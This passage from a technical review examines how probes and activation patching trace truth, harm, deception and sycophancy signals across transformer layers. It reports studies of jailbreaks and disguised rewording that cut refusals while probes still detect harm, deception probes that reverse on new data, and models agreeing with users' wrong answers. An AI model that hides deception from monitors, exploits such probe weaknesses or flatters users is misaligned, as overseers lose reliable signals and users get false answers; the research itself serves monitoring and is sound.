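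Finally, the layers where these patterns appear differ between models. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the direction for truth with and without background text in the prompt. The two directions were closest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, but between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models also came from different families, so size may not be the reason. In LLaVA-OneVision, which processes images as well as text, *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) found a much narrower pattern, in which the safety signal began to rise around layer 16, peaked at layer 17 and then declined.

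### Signs of a reliable representation

Transfer to new data has the best support, because it directly tests whether a probe depends on its training set. But one unseen dataset is not enough, since Geometry-Lite's average AUROC ranged from 0.763 to 0.996 depending on which benchmark Sim and Park left out.

There is also good evidence for reading several layers. On familiar benchmarks, Sim and Park's best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.941 and Geometry-Lite 0.955, but at a false-positive rate of 5%, the single layer caught 68.6% of unsafe prompts and Geometry-Lite 75.0%. On unseen benchmarks, the AUROCs were 0.842 and 0.898. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* that one direction at one well-chosen layer is enough to separate safe from unsafe text, which is nearly true on familiar benchmarks when measured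 by AUROC.

Sim and Park attribute this advantage to persistence, meaning that unsafe prompts stay on the unsafe side of the boundary over many layers. However, a simple weighted sum of the layer scores, which doesn't measure persistence, did almost as well as Geometry-Lite, with an AUROC of 0.954. The results therefore support combining layers more clearly than they support persistence.

A misleading cue can also persist through the residual stream. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports AUROCs of about 0.9 for harmfulness probes on a language model's earliest training checkpoints, including some close to its random starting weights. A network at that stage has learned almost nothing about harm, so the probes were probably detecting particular words. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* reports that the early scores fell sharply on new data or after the overlap in vocabulary was removed.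 High probe scores across many layers are useful evidence only if they stay high under both of these tests.

Evidence for stable directions is more mixed. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compared probes taken at the layer where a concept's direction had settled with probes taken where the concept was most separable. Removing the settled direction left less of the separation in 341 of 493 cases (69%). The researchers note that the settled layers come later, so the advantage may partly reflect additional processing.

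*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* also reports stable directions, with cosine similarities above 0.97 between directions fitted at the same layer on different random samples of one dataset. Each sample contained 80% of the data, so any two shared about 80% of their examples. The high similarity shows that the fit isn't very noisy, but not that the direction stays the same across layers or datasets. A direction that changes between layers can still be reliable. In the self-harm study, directions from the first and last thirds of the network had cosine similarities of only 0.14 to 0.38, while the probes kept improving with depth.

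An early onset, a steep slope and a steady climb are plausible but unproven signs of reliability. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* found that HERALD, which uses such measures, lost less accuracy than two simpler detectors when trained on one dataset and tested on another. But the paper didn't run that test with the final score alone, so the advantage could come from the height of the curve rather than its shape.

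## Interpreting a signal that fades in later layers

Some traces peak in the middle layers and then fall. When the feature is truth or harm, researchers often suspect that the model computed the right answer and then suppressed it. This can happen, and the best evidence is an experiment that tested whether removing the later layers restored the right answer. Most other reports rely on the curve alone, which could have at least four other causes.

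### Correct answers that later layers overwrite

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied how language models copy mistakes. Their prompts contained up to 40 solved classification examples, followed by a new one to classify. The example labels were all correct in one version of the prompts and all wrong in a consistent way in another. For instance, every vegetable in a toy dataset might be labelled "sport". They tested 11 models on 14 real datasets and used the logit lens to see which label each layer favoured.

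In early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or false. The two accuracy curves then separated sharply. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct examples and to fall with false ones.

To test whether the later layers caused the errors, they set the outputs of the attention steps, the feed-forward steps or both to zero after layer 16. The average accuracy of GPT-J, in percent, was:

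| Removed after layer 16 | False examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Feed-forward steps | 38.0 | 65.8 |
| Attention steps | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Both | 47.7 | 64.0 |

Removing late attention helped about as much as removing everything, which suggests that attention heads were copying the wrong labels. If the new case is "beet", such a head attends to the labels that followed "tomato" and "garlic", and makes the same label more likely for "beet". Halawi and colleagues looked for these heads with a score:

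score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to other labels) / (number of labels − 1)

With three possible labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of other vegetables and 0.2 on the remaining labels scores 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. Removing the five heads with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, cut the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9%. Removing five random heads had little effect. The researchers picked the five heads using only the toy dataset, so the improvement on the 14 real datasets doesn't come from choosing heads to fit those datasets.

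The effect was much smaller in other models. Removing late layers raised accuracy with false examples from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT2-XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in GPT-NeoX, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each figure. Even in GPT-J, false examples still lowered accuracy by 16 points without the late layers, compared with 28 points in the full model, so the late layers account for less than half of that drop.

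The late change is also not clearly a mistake. A model that answers "sport" for "beet" could be following the rule that the examples imply. Halawi and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment dataset. With the new labels, stopping at an earlier layer no longer gave accuracy above chance. The early correct answers therefore depended on the ordinary meaning of the labels, and the later layers gave more weight to the pattern in the prompt than to that meaning.

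### Five explanations for a fall

The experiment on GPT-J is good evidence that later layers can override a correct answer. Four other processes can produce a similar curve, and more than one of them may occur in the same model.

| Explanation | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|
| Later layers override the information | Removing or replacing what those layers add brings back the earlier answer |
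| The model turns the information into an output decision | The score falls about as much on prompts that the model handles correctly, while its coming answer becomes easier to read |
| The feature moves to a direction that the probe doesn't read | A probe fitted at the later layer recovers the signal |
| The label was ambiguous | The AUROC drops below 0.5, and a probe trained on cases where the possible labels disagree stays accurate |
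| The prompts differ in format | Harmless prompts in the same format produce the same curve |

A convincing test for override compares failures and successes on the same kind of prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied models that were told not to use a certain word. Runs where a model used the word anyway differed from successful runs only in late layers. Both groups had the same kind of instruction, so the prohibition itself can't explain the difference. To test whether the late layers caused the failure, the researchers copied in activations from a run without the prohibition, one layer at a time.

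**Conversion to an output decision.** A signal can fade even if no layer suppresses the feature. Near the output, the residual stream has to represent the next token, and in the Jacobian lens readings described earlier, that token replaced concepts in the last few layers. Suppose the average scores of deceptive and honest prompts stay 2 apart, but the standard deviation within each class grows from 1 to 2 because the activations also vary with the next token. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

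The layer at which a model's answer is determined can be hard to identify. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False" under three kinds of instruction, including one to deceive. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. The paper suggests that the model retains the facts and changes its output token in late layers, but acknowledges that probes can't prove this. A model that follows an instruction to deceive gives the opposite of the true answer, so a probe trained only on those prompts can predict the output by reading the truth and reversing it. Its accuracy at layer 14 therefore doesn't show that the output is already determined there. Training one probe on honest and deceptive prompts together would distinguish a representation of the output from a representation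 of the truth.

A change in a feature's direction can explain a fading signal only when a researcher uses a direction from one layer to measure the feature at other layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of its formation. At that cosine, a feature of constant strength would lose more than 70% of its score along the old direction.

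*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* found that the layers of four models fell into three blocks with similar directions within each block. The boundaries were at about 25% and 70% of the depth. A direction fitted halfway through the network may therefore work less well in the last 30% even if the feature is still there. The directions for pseudo-concepts, which the study used as a control, changed as much across layers as those for real concepts, so the change alone doesn't show that the model is hiding a particular concept.

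Jayabahu's truth probe was trained on ambiguous labels, which fitted both the true answer and the rewarded one, and it ended up reversed rather than at chance. A reversing curve has to cross 0.5 on its way down, so a score near 0.5 at a single layer doesn't show that the information is gone. The researcher needs to see whether the score stays near 0.5 in the layers that follow.

Differences in format matter most in studies of jailbreaks, because jailbreaks often surround a request with a lot of extra text. This text may change a probe's score even if the model's assessment of the request stays the same.

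### Deception probes at different depths

The deception probes that Boxo and colleagues trained were most accurate about two thirds of the way through the network and less accurate in later layers. In their abstract, they call the decline slight. In a follow-up, *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) call it slight in one passage and sharp in another. "Slight" is the safer description, because Boxo and colleagues plotted the curves without listing scores for each layer, and they don't describe a steep drop in their text.

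A plausible explanation for this decline is that later layers convert the model's representations into a prediction of the next token. The study applied its probes to the last token of a finished argument, where that prediction probably depends little on whether the argument was honest. A change in the direction that encodes the feature can't explain the decline, because the study trained a new probe at every layer. The decline would also be weak evidence of suppression, since the models had already written the deceptive arguments they were asked for.

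Moustafa and colleagues used the reported peak to choose a depth for their own probes. They trained the probes partly on DolusChat, a dataset of deceptive chat replies, and tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open models. They compared probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. The table lists the AUROC of their logistic regression probe, then the AUROC of a probe trained on other examples from the same test dataset.

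| What the model lies about | Trained on other lies, 20% depth | Trained on other lies, 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 20% depth | Trained on the same dataset, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answers to exam questions on dangerous subjects | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
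| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Detection was better at the deeper layer for the first two kinds of lie and worse for the exam questions. Neither layer is in the last third of the network, so the comparison doesn't test whether detection declines there. Two layers are also too few to show where detection peaks in each case.

On the exam questions, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.64 at the shallower depth to 0.31 at the deeper one. Reversing the deeper scores would give 0.69, slightly better than 0.64, so the lies were about as easy to separate at both depths, but the probe ranked them the wrong way round at the deeper one. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may lose the surface cues that the probe relies on, but that would bring the AUROC closer to 0.5 rather than well below it.

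The probe trained on the same dataset improved from 0.75 to 0.82 over the same depths, which also suggests that the information was still there. This comparison is less direct than Jayabahu's, which used the same activations for both probes. Moustafa and colleagues trained the second probe on tokens that came after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. The question may have prompted the model to process its answer again, and so to represent something it hadn't represented during the original response.

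Reversed scores seem to be common when deception probes are tested on new data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested five linear probes and found that each had a statistically significant reversal on at least one new dataset. But a reversal in one model doesn't mean another model will show one. In Gemma-2-27B, the transferred probe at about the same relative depth scored 0.48 on the exam questions, although that probe's training examples also covered more kinds of lie.

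The kind of lie in the training data affects how performance changes with depth. When Moustafa and colleagues trained only on omissions, the average AUROC was the highest at 20% depth but dropped substantially at 66%, where training only on exaggerations was best. Someone who trained only on omissions might conclude from this drop that the model's representation of deception had weakened, even though another training set would have given a different curve.

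### Jailbreaks and late layers

Zhou, Yu and colleagues argued in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) that models recognise jailbreaks early but fail to connect that recognition to refusal. They trained simple classifiers at each layer to separate ordinary requests, plain malicious requests and jailbreaks. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a linear classifier's accuracy was about chance (31%) on the input vectors, 85% after the first layer and 98% after the third.

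Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the middle layers. Plain malicious requests tended to produce words with negative associations, while ordinary requests tended to produce positive ones. Jailbreaks produced a mixture or mainly positive words. They conclude that jailbreaks break the link between the early layers' recognition of a malicious request and these middle-layer responses.

To test this, they replaced the final token's activation at layer 23 of a malicious request with one from harmless requests. The share of malicious requests the model complied with rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 0% to 1.7% in Llama-2-7B. Changing the state at that layer alone can therefore prevent a refusal, though much less often in some models than in others. The experiment doesn't show that jailbreaks work the same way.

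The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence of early recognition than it seems. Because jailbreaks were a separate class, the classifier could have identified them by their unusual wording without detecting the harmful request inside. Its high accuracy after only three layers suggests that it relied on vocabulary and format, as the harmfulness probes that Wang and colleagues tested also appeared to do.

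A better test is to train a probe on plain harmful and harmless requests, then apply it to harmful requests in a jailbreak format. *Before the Last Token* (2026) did this and found that the detection rate fell from 95.0% to 72.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.6% to 86.9% in Mistral-7B and from 95.0% to 63.6% in OLMo3-7B. The probes also flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest test set. Much of the signal therefore survives the change of format, but some of what survives may be a response to suspicious wording.

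**A fall after layer 66.** The most striking late fall comes from Hoffend, a student who tested one 80-layer model, Llama-3.1-70B. The study used 300 sets of three prompts: a base question, a harmful or jailbreak variant, and a paraphrase of the base. The signal at each layer was

signal = distance(base, variant) − distance(base, paraphrase)

where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the activations. For plain harmful requests, the signal peaked between layers 75 and 77, then fell by 6% to 13% before the output. For the 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%.

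Hoffend suggests that later layers may override the model's recognition of a jailbreak, but notes that differences in format could also explain the fading signal. The study can't separate the two explanations because it had no harmless requests in a jailbreak format. Format is an especially strong candidate for at least some of the comparisons. In the jailbreak example that Hoffend published, the variant makes the same request as the base question and only adds jailbreak wording, so the signal for that pair measures the effect of the wording rather than a difference in harm. If the model is about to give similar replies to both prompts, their activations should become more alike near the output, which alone would make the signal fall.

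Only one of the 300 prompts met the study's threshold for suppression, which was based on the average signal up to layer 20 minus the average after layer 50. This threshold wasn't suited to finding an override so late in the network, because a peak at layer 66 raises the second average and makes the prompt look less suppressed. The result is evidence against a signal that is strong in the first quarter of the network and weak after layer 50, but it provides little evidence about a fall after layer 66.

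**Signals that persist when the model complies.** The broadest evidence comes from *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). Liu, He and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes at every layer and tested their approach on seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Rewording harmful requests to disguise them reduced refusals by 41% but reduced mid-layer probe performance by only 6%. Information associated with harm was therefore often still readable when the model complied.

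In Qwen3-4B, the signal faded for one type of disguised prompt, which the probes detected in early layers but mostly missed in the final ones. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, wording added before the request mainly weakened detection in deep layers, while wording added after it mainly weakened detection in middle layers. A general mechanism that suppressed the harm signal in late layers would not obviously produce this difference, so prompt format probably explains part of it.

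Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the decisive override happens late. They compared Qwen2.5-7B's activations for harmful requests with those for disguised versions of them. The cosine similarity was about 0.7 to 0.8 through much of the network, then dropped below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28. But this drop doesn't show where the override happens, because if the model refuses one prompt and answers the other, their activations have to diverge before the output, wherever the cause lies.

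This late divergence is the opposite of the pattern in Hoffend's jailbreaks, where the activations grew more alike near the output, yet both studies suggest an override. Both results could arise from the later layers converting the model's internal representations into output. Activations for two prompts should converge or diverge depending on whether the model is about to produce similar or different text.

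It is also somewhat unclear what the probes in the USENIX study detected. They were trained on 1,000 harmful descriptions based on explicit images and 1,000 harmless descriptions of home scenes. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 91.1% of prompts in a benchmark of jailbreaks about illegal and prohibited activities, which is impressive transfer from such narrow data. But a probe that flagged any unusual prompt could do equally well, because the benchmark contains only jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues themselves say that a high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the information a probe detects.

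### Ordinary conversion or an unreliable representation

A modest fall in the signal over the last few layers needs no special explanation if it also occurs when the model behaves well. Boxo and colleagues found a modest decline in these layers, but they didn't compare it across good and bad behaviour. Anyone building a monitor can read the signal from an earlier layer instead.

A fading signal is more worrying if a late-layer probe still detects plain harmful requests but misses disguised ones, as in Qwen3-4B. Conversion that affected all prompts equally would lower the probe's scores on both. If only the disguised requests become hard to detect, the representation the probe reads is unreliable, at least for monitoring. For example, the probe may have learned to detect the coming refusal instead of the harm, so it would miss the harmful requests that the model accepts. Training the probe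 on some harmful requests that the model accepted would test this.

If the new probe stays accurate, the model still represents the harm, and the first probe was measuring something else. If its accuracy falls to chance and stays there, a linear probe can no longer find the information at that token. The model could still encode it in a nonlinear form, or at an earlier token where attention in later layers can retrieve it. A researcher would need to test more token positions and try a nonlinear probe before concluding that the network no longer represents the harm.

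To show that later layers overrode information represented earlier, a researcher also has to change the suspected layers and recover the earlier answer, as Halawi and colleagues did. The same applies to sycophancy, where a model may represent the right answer and still agree with a user who is wrong. A harm signal that persists while the model complies doesn't establish an override, because the signal may never have affected whether the model refuses. If so, strengthening it in later layers might not change the model's behaviour.

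## Testing a trace by intervening on the network

To find out whether a model uses the feature in a trace, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the answer changes. In the Sydney example, if the signal that the user is wrong affects the answer, weakening that signal should make the model agree with the user more often.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

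1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the answer in the third run moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activation contains something that affects the answer. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The restoration formula puts the result on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery:

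restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, restoration is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75. Repeating this at every layer gives a causal curve to compare with the probe's curve.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences to probabilities because each component adds to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But a logit difference can improve even when a patch merely damages the model, because the damage may push the two logits together. In the example, this would move the difference from −1 to 0 and give a restoration of 0.25, although the patch brought back no information about Paris. Looking at the two logits separately reveals this.

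The method of corrupting the input can also change the curve. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the subject for a similar one with adding random noise to the subject's input vectors. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping the subject produced a peak two to five times lower. They suspect noise puts the model into states it never enters in normal use.

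If the patch replaces the whole residual stream at the last token, the informative part of the restoration curve is where it starts to rise, and a high value in late layers means little. The next-token prediction depends only on the final vector at that position, so copying this vector after the last layer always gives a restoration of 1.

Patching a component changes everything that later components read from it, whereas path patching changes only a single connection. Suppose patching head A restores 0.6 of the answer. If patching only the connection from A to a later head B restores 0.5, A acts mainly through B. If it restores almost nothing, A acts mainly through other paths.

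### Removing and adding a direction

A researcher can also act on the direction that a probe has found. With v for the direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation h gives

h′ = h − (v·h) v

and steering with strength α gives

h′ = h + αv

In the earlier toy stream, h was (1, 2), v was (0.6, 0.8) and the score was 2.2. Removing v from h leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has a score of 0. Researchers often remove a direction at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise write it back.

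Any large change to an activation can alter the output, so these experiments need a control that changes the activation by the same amount in a random direction. Simply removing a random direction usually changes it too little. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between an activation and a random direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. Suppose an activation has length 40 and a score of 4 along the harm direction. Removing the harm direction moves the activation by 4, but removing a random direction moves it by only about 0.6. The output might barely change after the random removal even if the model were sensitive to any change of length 4, so the control should move the activation by 4 in a random direction.

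A direction can affect a behavior more than a random direction does without being specific to that behavior. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction can causally influence sycophancy without targeting it specifically. For example, suppressing a direction for general agreement would also make the model contradict users who are right, so the test set should include such users.

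Steering can also test whether two behaviours share a representation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes for agreement on facts and for agreement on opinions, then tested each kind of direction on the other behaviour. If a probe transfers, the same information is readable in both cases. If steering also transfers, the direction affects both behaviours.

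### Necessary and sufficient components

The direction of copying determines what a patch can show. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean activations they replace were necessary to maintain it.

A component can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two attention heads detect harm, and the model refuses depending on what they detect:

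| How the model combines the heads | Restore one head in a run where both are corrupted | Remove one head from a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Refusal returns | Refusal continues |
| Both heads are needed | No refusal | Refusal stops |

In the first case, removing the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. In the second, restoring them one at a time would suggest the same.

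Networks can also compensate for damage while they run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this self-repair for individual heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The paper found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it added back more than the head had contributed.

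Perhaps 30% of this repair occurs without any change in the output of later heads or feed-forward steps. The model rescales the final vector according to its length, and removing a head often makes the vector shorter, which increases the scaling factor. Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5. If removing the head also increases the scaling factor by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Setting a head's output to zero can change the vector's length a lot, which is one reason to replace the output with the same head's output from another prompt instead.

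A weak effect from removing one component is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it. It helps to remove all the suspected components together, or to remove the direction they write.

### From a sycophancy trace to a patch

*When Truth Is Overridden* used both a trace and a patch to study sycophancy. Seven models of similar size answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. When the user added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. This figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't measure how often they abandoned a correct answer. A model guessing at random would agree with the user 25% of the time.

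To follow the preference through the layers, the researchers used the logit lens to get a score for each of the four letters, then calculated

decision score of an option = (its logit − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

If the logits for A, B, C and D are 4, 6, 2 and 3, the decision score is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The option with the highest logit always scores 1, however small its lead, so a score of 1 on a single question doesn't mean that the model is confident.

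In Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores with and without the user's opinion were similar in layers 1 to 10 and separated between about layers 16 and 19. The paper puts the turning point near layer 19. The correct answer pulled ahead when the opinion was absent, but the user's answer did when it was present, and in that case the correct answer had no strong lead at any layer. This differs from the few-shot experiments of Halawi and colleagues, where early layers did as well with false examples as with correct ones.

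The researchers also compared the lens's full output distributions for the two prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence stayed small until around layer 23 and then rose sharply. They interpret the delay as two stages: the model's output preference shifts first, and its deeper representations change afterwards. A simpler possible explanation is that the divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a change in the ranking of four letters barely affects it until the model gives those letters substantial probability.

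In the patching experiment, copying an activation from the plain run into the opinion run reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse raised it to 47%. But the researchers patched layer 32, the model's last layer, because the divergence was greatest there. Almost no computation remains at that point, so the patch mostly transfers a finished answer and cannot show what happens at layer 19 or 23.

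### Where the opinion enters

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, patched every layer of the same model. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the options' labels or texts. At least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer on 32.8% of these questions. Where the answer changed, they copied the last token's activation from the run without an opinion into the run with the wrong opinion, one layer at a time.

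Restoration began to rise around layer 12. To identify this early effect, the researchers made a control prompt that contained no opinion but swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. The model's answer also changed from D to B with this prompt, but only because B now labeled the correct text. Patching between the plain and control prompts had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17.

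The two curves suggest that the last token begins to receive information about the user's opinion at about layer 12 and the letter of the answer at layer 17. The logit lens showed no preference before layer 17 because the opinion was not yet in a form that resembled an output. A researcher who relied on the lens would have placed the start of sycophancy about five layers too late.

Patching individual heads separated the two steps. A few heads before layer 17, the "opinion heads", affected the answer only when the user had stated an opinion. Later heads affected it in both comparisons, and seem to retrieve whichever answer the model will give. Probes on the opinion heads recovered the user's answer but little about the correct one. Probes on the later heads recovered the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run.

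Chen and colleagues selected questions where the opinion changed the answer, so sycophancy started at 100%. Copying the outputs of just four opinion heads from the plain run reduced it to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

The opinion heads seem to point to an answer more than they contain it. When Chen and colleagues copied a retrieval head's output from one question into an unrelated one, the first question's wrong answer became much more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect. Eight of the ten most important opinion heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so these heads do more than copy a letter.

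*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar process with persuasive text. A small set of middle-layer heads copied whichever option they attended to. Heads in earlier layers responded to persuasive keywords and changed a feature at the option tokens, which made the copying heads attend to the wrong option. In both studies, the model looks up the wrong answer, and this process doesn't require it to have first preferred the right one.

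### Heads that respond to false claims

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey tested twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion. One set of prompts had the form "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?", with X right or wrong. Another asked whether a statement was true or false. For each task, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their outputs differed between right and wrong claims. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same for both tasks.

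In Gemma-2-2B, 13 heads were shared. Setting their outputs to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. So these heads help this model resist a user's false claim, but it judges isolated statements about as well without them. Path patching supports the link between the tasks, since the effects on sycophancy and on judging statements had a correlation of 0.993 across 275 connections in this model.

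The heads don't have the same role in every model. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Qwen's factual accuracy was 50% before and after, the same as guessing on equal numbers of true and false statements. Unlike Gemma's result, this isn't evidence that the model kept its ability to tell true statements from false ones.

Pandey also compared the shared heads with randomly chosen ones, and with random heads whose output weights were equally large. The table gives the change in the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing after silencing each set:

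| Model | Shared heads | Heads of matched size | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

In Mistral, the shared heads look 45 times as important as random heads but only 1.5 times as important as heads with similarly large outputs, so most of their apparent importance may come from output size. In the other three models, the effect remains clear even when the shared heads are compared with heads matched for output size.

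Training can reduce sycophancy without removing the heads. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. An auditor who measured only behaviour would miss how much of the mechanism remained.

### Why removal fails at 70 billion parameters

In the 70-billion-parameter models, the shared heads pass Pandey's sufficiency test but fail the necessity test. The table gives the results in percent. The sufficiency figure is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that copying in clean outputs closed. For necessity, Pandey replaced each head's output with its average, and a positive number means this had the expected effect.

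| Model | Sufficiency, shared heads | Sufficiency, random heads | Necessity, shared heads | Necessity, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1 | 0.7 | −5.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2 | −3.4 | −20.1 | −3.4 |

Pandey attributes this to redundancy. The 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B are about 1% of its 5,120 heads. If other heads write the same signal, the model can lose these 57 and still have it. But supplying the signal through the same 57 heads can still change the answer, as in the example where either of two heads was enough to cause a refusal.

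Removing a direction avoids this problem because it deletes the signal regardless of which heads wrote it. Pandey removed the average difference between prompts with wrong and right opinions, which amounts to a signal that the user is mistaken. Sycophancy rose by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 in Llama-3.3-70B. By Heimersheim and Nanda's definition, this tests the necessity of a direction instead of a set of heads, although Pandey counts it among the sufficiency results. At this size, the direction seems to matter even though no small group of heads is indispensable.

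The evidence for redundancy is incomplete. Removing the heads from Llama-3.1-70B changed the rate of sycophancy by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +17, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as that of removing the direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy started at only 3.5%, and removing the heads had a sizeable effect opposite to the one expected. Redundancy alone would produce an effect near zero, so self-repair that overcorrects, or heads with other functions, may also be involved. The heads also restore only 13% of the gap, which is weak support for calling them "sufficient".

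### Did the model register the error?

Pandey concludes that the models detect the user's mistake and agree anyway. The curves in *When Truth Is Overridden* suggest that a preference for the correct answer never forms. If that is right, later layers have no such preference to override, although the paper also describes the result as learned knowledge being overridden.

Pandey's evidence includes another set of logit-lens curves. At each layer, Pandey took the average log-odds for the correct response in trials where the model resisted the user and subtracted the average in trials where it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, this difference peaked at 20.12 at layer 19 of 26 and ended at 8.87, so the peak was 127% above the final value. The peak was 89% above the final value in Mistral-7B and 0% above it in Llama-3.1-70B, where the difference was largest at the last layer. Pandey interprets the peak in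 the smaller models as a correct answer that later layers override, and suggests that in the largest model the override is spread over many layers.

But the curve shows the difference between two groups of trials, so it can peak without any override. Suppose the log-odds of the correct response fall from 14 to 5 in trials where the model resists, and rise from −6 to −4 in trials where it agrees. The difference then falls from 20 to 9, although the model never favoured the correct response in the trials where it agreed. A separate curve for the trials where it agreed would show whether the model ever favoured the correct response in them.

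Qwen3-8B provides better evidence that a model can represent the error. It agreed with every false claim in the held-out set, yet a probe trained on its activations to distinguish wrong from right opinions also separated false from true statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. Its activations therefore probably contained information about the error even when it agreed, though this doesn't show that it ever favoured disagreeing.

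The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. A model can represent "the user's claim is false" without ranking the correct letter first among four. Chen and colleagues make the related point that Pandey's method of contrasting wrong opinions with right ones probably finds heads that track truth rather than heads that carry the opinion.

Which heads matter also depends on the kind of pressure. Chen and colleagues found that when a user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others strongly encoded the model's original correct answer and apparently suppressed it. This is closer to Pandey's account, but the model had already written the correct answer in the conversation, so the heads could have read it from there. Gemma-2-9B could not provide a second test because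 it rarely changed its answer under this pressure, which left only 12 usable examples.

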